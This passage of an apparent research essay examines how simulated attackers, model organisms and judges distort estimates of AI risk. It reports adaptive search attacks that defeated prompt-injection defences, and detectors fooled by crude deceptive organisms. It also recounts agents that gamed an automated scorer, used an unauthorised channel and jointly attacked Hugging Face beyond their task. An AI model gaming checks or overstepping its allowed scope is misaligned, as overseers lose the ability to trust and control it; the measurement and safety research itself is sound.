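The runs in which the attacker stays in role may well be the easier ones. Suppose half the goals are mild and half are severe. The attacker stays in role in 60% of runs with mild goals and 20% of runs with severe goals. When it stays in role, it succeeds on 70% of mild goals and 30% of severe ones. An attacker that never broke role would therefore succeed on 50% of goals overall. But three quarters of the runs that stay in role have mild goals, so the success rate among those runs is 60%. Calculating the success rate separately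 for mild and severe goals and then averaging the two gives 50% again, though this corrects only for differences that the researcher recorded.

The bias could also go the other way. If courteous replies make the attacker more likely to drop its role, and courteous targets are also easier to fool, then the runs in which the attacker stays in role will tend to be those with harder targets.

Dividing also gives the wrong answer when an attack can succeed at any turn, as most jailbreaks can. Suppose an attacker that stays in role has the same chance of success at every turn and a 50% chance of succeeding within 30 turns. Many of its successes come before it would have broken role, so the test measures a success rate of about 31%. Dividing that by 0.36 gives 85%, far above the true 50%.

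The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, handles this better. At each turn, it takes the runs that are still in role and haven't yet succeeded, and calculates the share that succeed at that turn. Multiplying together the chances of not succeeding at each turn gives the chance of failing throughout. Subtracting that from 1 gives the estimated success rate, which is 50% in this example. A run that breaks role at turn 12 still contributes its first 11 turns. The method works only if the breaks are unrelated to the chance of success, so it doesn't solve the problem of mild and severe goals.

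### When the chance of breaking role changes

If the chance of breaking role varies, the share of runs that survive is

$$s(n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-h_t)$$

where $h_t$, the hazard, is the chance that a run breaks at turn $t$ if it has lasted until then. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses this framework for conversations of up to eight rounds in which someone challenges a model's correct answer, and counts the first wrong answer as the failure.

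The hazard often isn't constant. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. In 84,540 runs with eight models, about 6% of agents gave in at the first step and about 17% had given in by the end. A constant hazard with the same total would be about 1% a step. The hazard was nearly flat for some models, spiked early for others and had two peaks for still others.

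Some of these agents were playing a child who craved marshmallows, so they weren't necessarily breaking role when they gave in. But if simulated attackers behave similarly, a forecast for turn 30 based on the first few turns could be badly wrong. A model that mostly breaks role at the start would look much less persistent than it is.

Even a long test can mislead. Suppose an attacker never drops its role on half the goals and has a 6% chance of dropping it at each turn on the other half. Across all runs, the hazard (the chance that an attacker still in role drops it on a given turn) starts at 3% and falls below 1% by turn 30, because most of the runs prone to breaking have already done so. After 30 turns, 58% of runs are still in role, compared with 40% if the hazard had stayed at 3%. The overall curve could suggest that attackers become more stable over time, although the hazard never changed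 for any goal.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but later concluded from newer data that agents' hazard does fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't establish this, because differences in difficulty between tasks could make the hazard seem to fall even if it stays constant or rises within each task.

Running the same goal more than once helps show whether the attacker's chance of lasting varies by goal. In the example with two kinds of goal, the attacker would last through two runs on the same goal about 51% of the time. If its chance of lasting were 58% for every goal, it would last through both runs only 33% of the time.

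Repetition still doesn't show whether the first 10 turns of a 30-turn attack are like a 10-turn attack. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on a task with checkable steps, using two open reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to work from. Zhao measured whether steps were correct, not whether a model stayed in role, but a researcher could apply the same design to a simulated attacker. The attacker would get the same goal with a limit of 10 turns and then 30, and the researcher would compare how often it is still in role at turn 10.

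### Weak attackers and defences that looked strong

The best reason to worry that tests understate risk is that a simulated attacker's weaknesses can only reduce the number of real successes, whether it refuses, loses the role, lacks skill or runs out of attempts. The developer also hopes for a low number, so nobody has much reason to question one.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of how large the error can be. It reports new attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program run with little compute. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

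The attackers adapted to each defence, either through a search that revised their most promising attempts or through reinforcement learning. The table compares a fixed attack with the search, which used up to 800 queries, on 80 prompt-injection cases.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
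| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filters suspicious text) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini looked immune to the fixed attack even without a defence, so that attack couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. The search suggests that some of them did, but this is uncertain because each case had only one search and results vary a good deal between searches.

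The search also succeeded more often when it included details of how the defence worked. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, its success rate was 76% without those details and 95% with them.

The older tests were mostly weak for reasons other than a model losing its role, which can't happen with a fixed list of attacks. So these results show how much a weak adversary can make a test underestimate risk, but not how much of the weakness in today's automated attackers comes from failing to stay in role. Still, an attacker that stops adapting to its target at turn 12 loses its main advantage over a fixed list.

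Even the search missed weaknesses that people found in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, which had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the search and the participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and a developer could easily have mistaken that plateau for the limit of what any attacker could do.

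### Crude organisms and detectors that look good

A detector can look good because the model organism or simulated sandbagger it is tested on is easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to hostility. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The difference revealed what the training was about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, it corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments".

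An investigating model then used this information to try to work out the purpose of the training. It did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The result covers 33 organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

A detector could therefore score well just by detecting recent training on one narrow topic. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to examples that all share a theme. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though the model sometimes learned the intended trait less well.

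A weak simulated adversary can distort a comparison of tools. AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) tested five tools that read or alter a model's activations. Against document-trained organisms with the milder secrecy training, the tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Against organisms with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

A crude simulated adversary can also make a good detector look bad. Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception, a learned response, from tactical deception, which depends on what the deceiver thinks others believe. A dog might whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, because whining has worked before. If it keeps whining in the same way at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, it is probably repeating a habit, whereas a poker player in that position would change the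 bluff.

The model trained to give Alice wrong answers may be more like the dog, and a detector that correctly ignored it would score lower. A high score on a crude model organism may therefore overstate the detector's ability, and a low score may understate it. The score alone doesn't show which has happened.

### Adversaries that exceed the real threat

A simulated adversary can also be too strong, because risk depends on the attackers a system will actually meet. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker started from a model with no safety training and received the part of each paper that explained the defence. It had 32 separate sessions of five attempts for each test case. Few criminals have all of these advantages, and one who relies on a commercial model must first get past its refusals.

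Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Otherwise, a test measures the tester's budget as much as the defence. This argument is convincing for judging whether a defence can be broken at all, especially since one person can find an attack and many others can copy it. But it doesn't justify treating a 95% success rate as the chance that an ordinary attack will work.

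Part of a high success rate may also come from the number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study in which one jailbreak method was rated more effective than another after getting 392 attempts per goal to the other's one. They also sent Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a different study, without any jailbreak. They generated 50 replies per prompt, at a setting that made the replies highly random, and at least one reply was judged successful for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, although the two figures come from different judges. Some of the prompts were also barely harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

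Errors by the judge distort the rate as well. If a judge recognises a share $\text{TPR}$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $\text{FPR}$ of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is

$$M = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two targets that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two, one target appears to have a rate of 46% and the other 60%. When the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to give

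$$\alpha = \frac{M - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

A judge that counts failures as successes can hide an attacker's weakness, because its false positives offset the successes the attacker misses. For the second target in that example, the judge recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes. If the same judge scored the attacker that really succeeds 18% of the time, the measured success rate would be $0.9 \times 0.18 + 0.3 \times 0.82 \approx 41\%$. This is close to the 50% that an attacker with perfect persistence would achieve, but about 60% of the reported successes would be false.

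An attacker that learns from its score can distort the estimate further. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attackers had learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, without really defeating the defence. They checked their attacks by hand to keep such cases out of the results.

### An attack that nobody assigned

Simulated attackers are supposed to stand in for real ones, and in July 2026 researchers got a real case to compare them with. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although the attack was not part of their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel they weren't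 supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the agents already active in the channel quickly joined it. The wider effort to cheat went on for days, and some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the rest.

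These agents differed from a model that has to be talked into playing an attacker and then drifts back to being helpful. The default assistant persona normally completes tasks, so drifting back towards it wouldn't necessarily have weakened this attack. Messages from the other agents also reminded each agent of the shared goal. If drift doesn't weaken such an attack, an estimate based on how quickly a prompted villain loses its role may badly underestimate how long an agent would keep pursuing its own task. A test with one attacker and one target would also miss anything that depends on hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

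A simulated adversary could overstate other parts of the threat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary under the same title that the agents seemed motivated mostly to deceive the scorer and only rarely to deceive people. A simulated schemer that carefully lies to its human overseers would test for behavior that played little part here.

One incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate or a hazard rate, and METR investigated this one because it had happened. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The case is good evidence that an unassigned attack can last for days, but it doesn't show how often agents would start one.

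### Checking a simulated adversary

The easiest improvement is to report how often the model stayed in role, counting refusals, broken roles and failures in role separately. Judges may disagree about when a role has broken, as they did about echoing. If one judge finds that 40% of accepted runs stayed in role and another finds 55%, the same measured 18% becomes 50% using the first judge's figure and 36% using the second's. Reports should therefore include the judge's error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a published success rate unless the original logs are very detailed.

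Whether to correct a risk estimate for refusals depends on the threat. If the threat is a criminal using a released model, that model's refusals are part of the protection, and the estimate should include them. If the threat is an unlocked model or a system with its own hostile goals, the estimate should exclude them. It is harder to justify leaving in the effect of a model dropping its role as attacker, because a human criminal could restart the model or take over from it.

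A test also needs a control. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini without any defence, which should have been enough to rule it out as a test of defences. For a longer interaction, a researcher could give the target a known weakness that takes 25 turns to exploit, then check whether the attacker exploits it.

Testing attackers of several strengths shows whether attack success is still rising with attacker strength, and Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap curve is one way to extrapolate from the results. But the attackers have to stay in role equally often. If a larger model stays in role in 70% of accepted runs instead of 40%, its measured success rises from 18% to about 32% even if it is no more skilled. Extrapolation is impossible when every attacker scores zero, as the Flash models did against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. Capability, budget, knowledge of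 the defence and persistence all affect success, so it makes sense to vary each separately.

Human attackers are a useful check because they don't slip into a helpful assistant persona, but the human baseline varies widely with how success is measured. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the participants together broke all 29 scenarios. Three people tried every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Success per submission was much lower. For example, only 0.4% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode when MELON was protecting it. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, so a fair comparison would fix the number of attempts.

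Just as a test can vary the attacker, a test of a detector can use several kinds of organism, including some trained on data mixed with ordinary text. It should also include innocent models with odd habits, since they caused many of the false accusations in the auditing game. Researchers should test the organisms before relying on them. Smith and colleagues suggest putting a model into closely related scenarios that change what it believes and checking whether its actions change. If a supposed deceiver tells the same lie to an evaluator who has just said that they know the truth, it is probably repeating a habit, and a detector's score on it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a model that deceives for a purpose.
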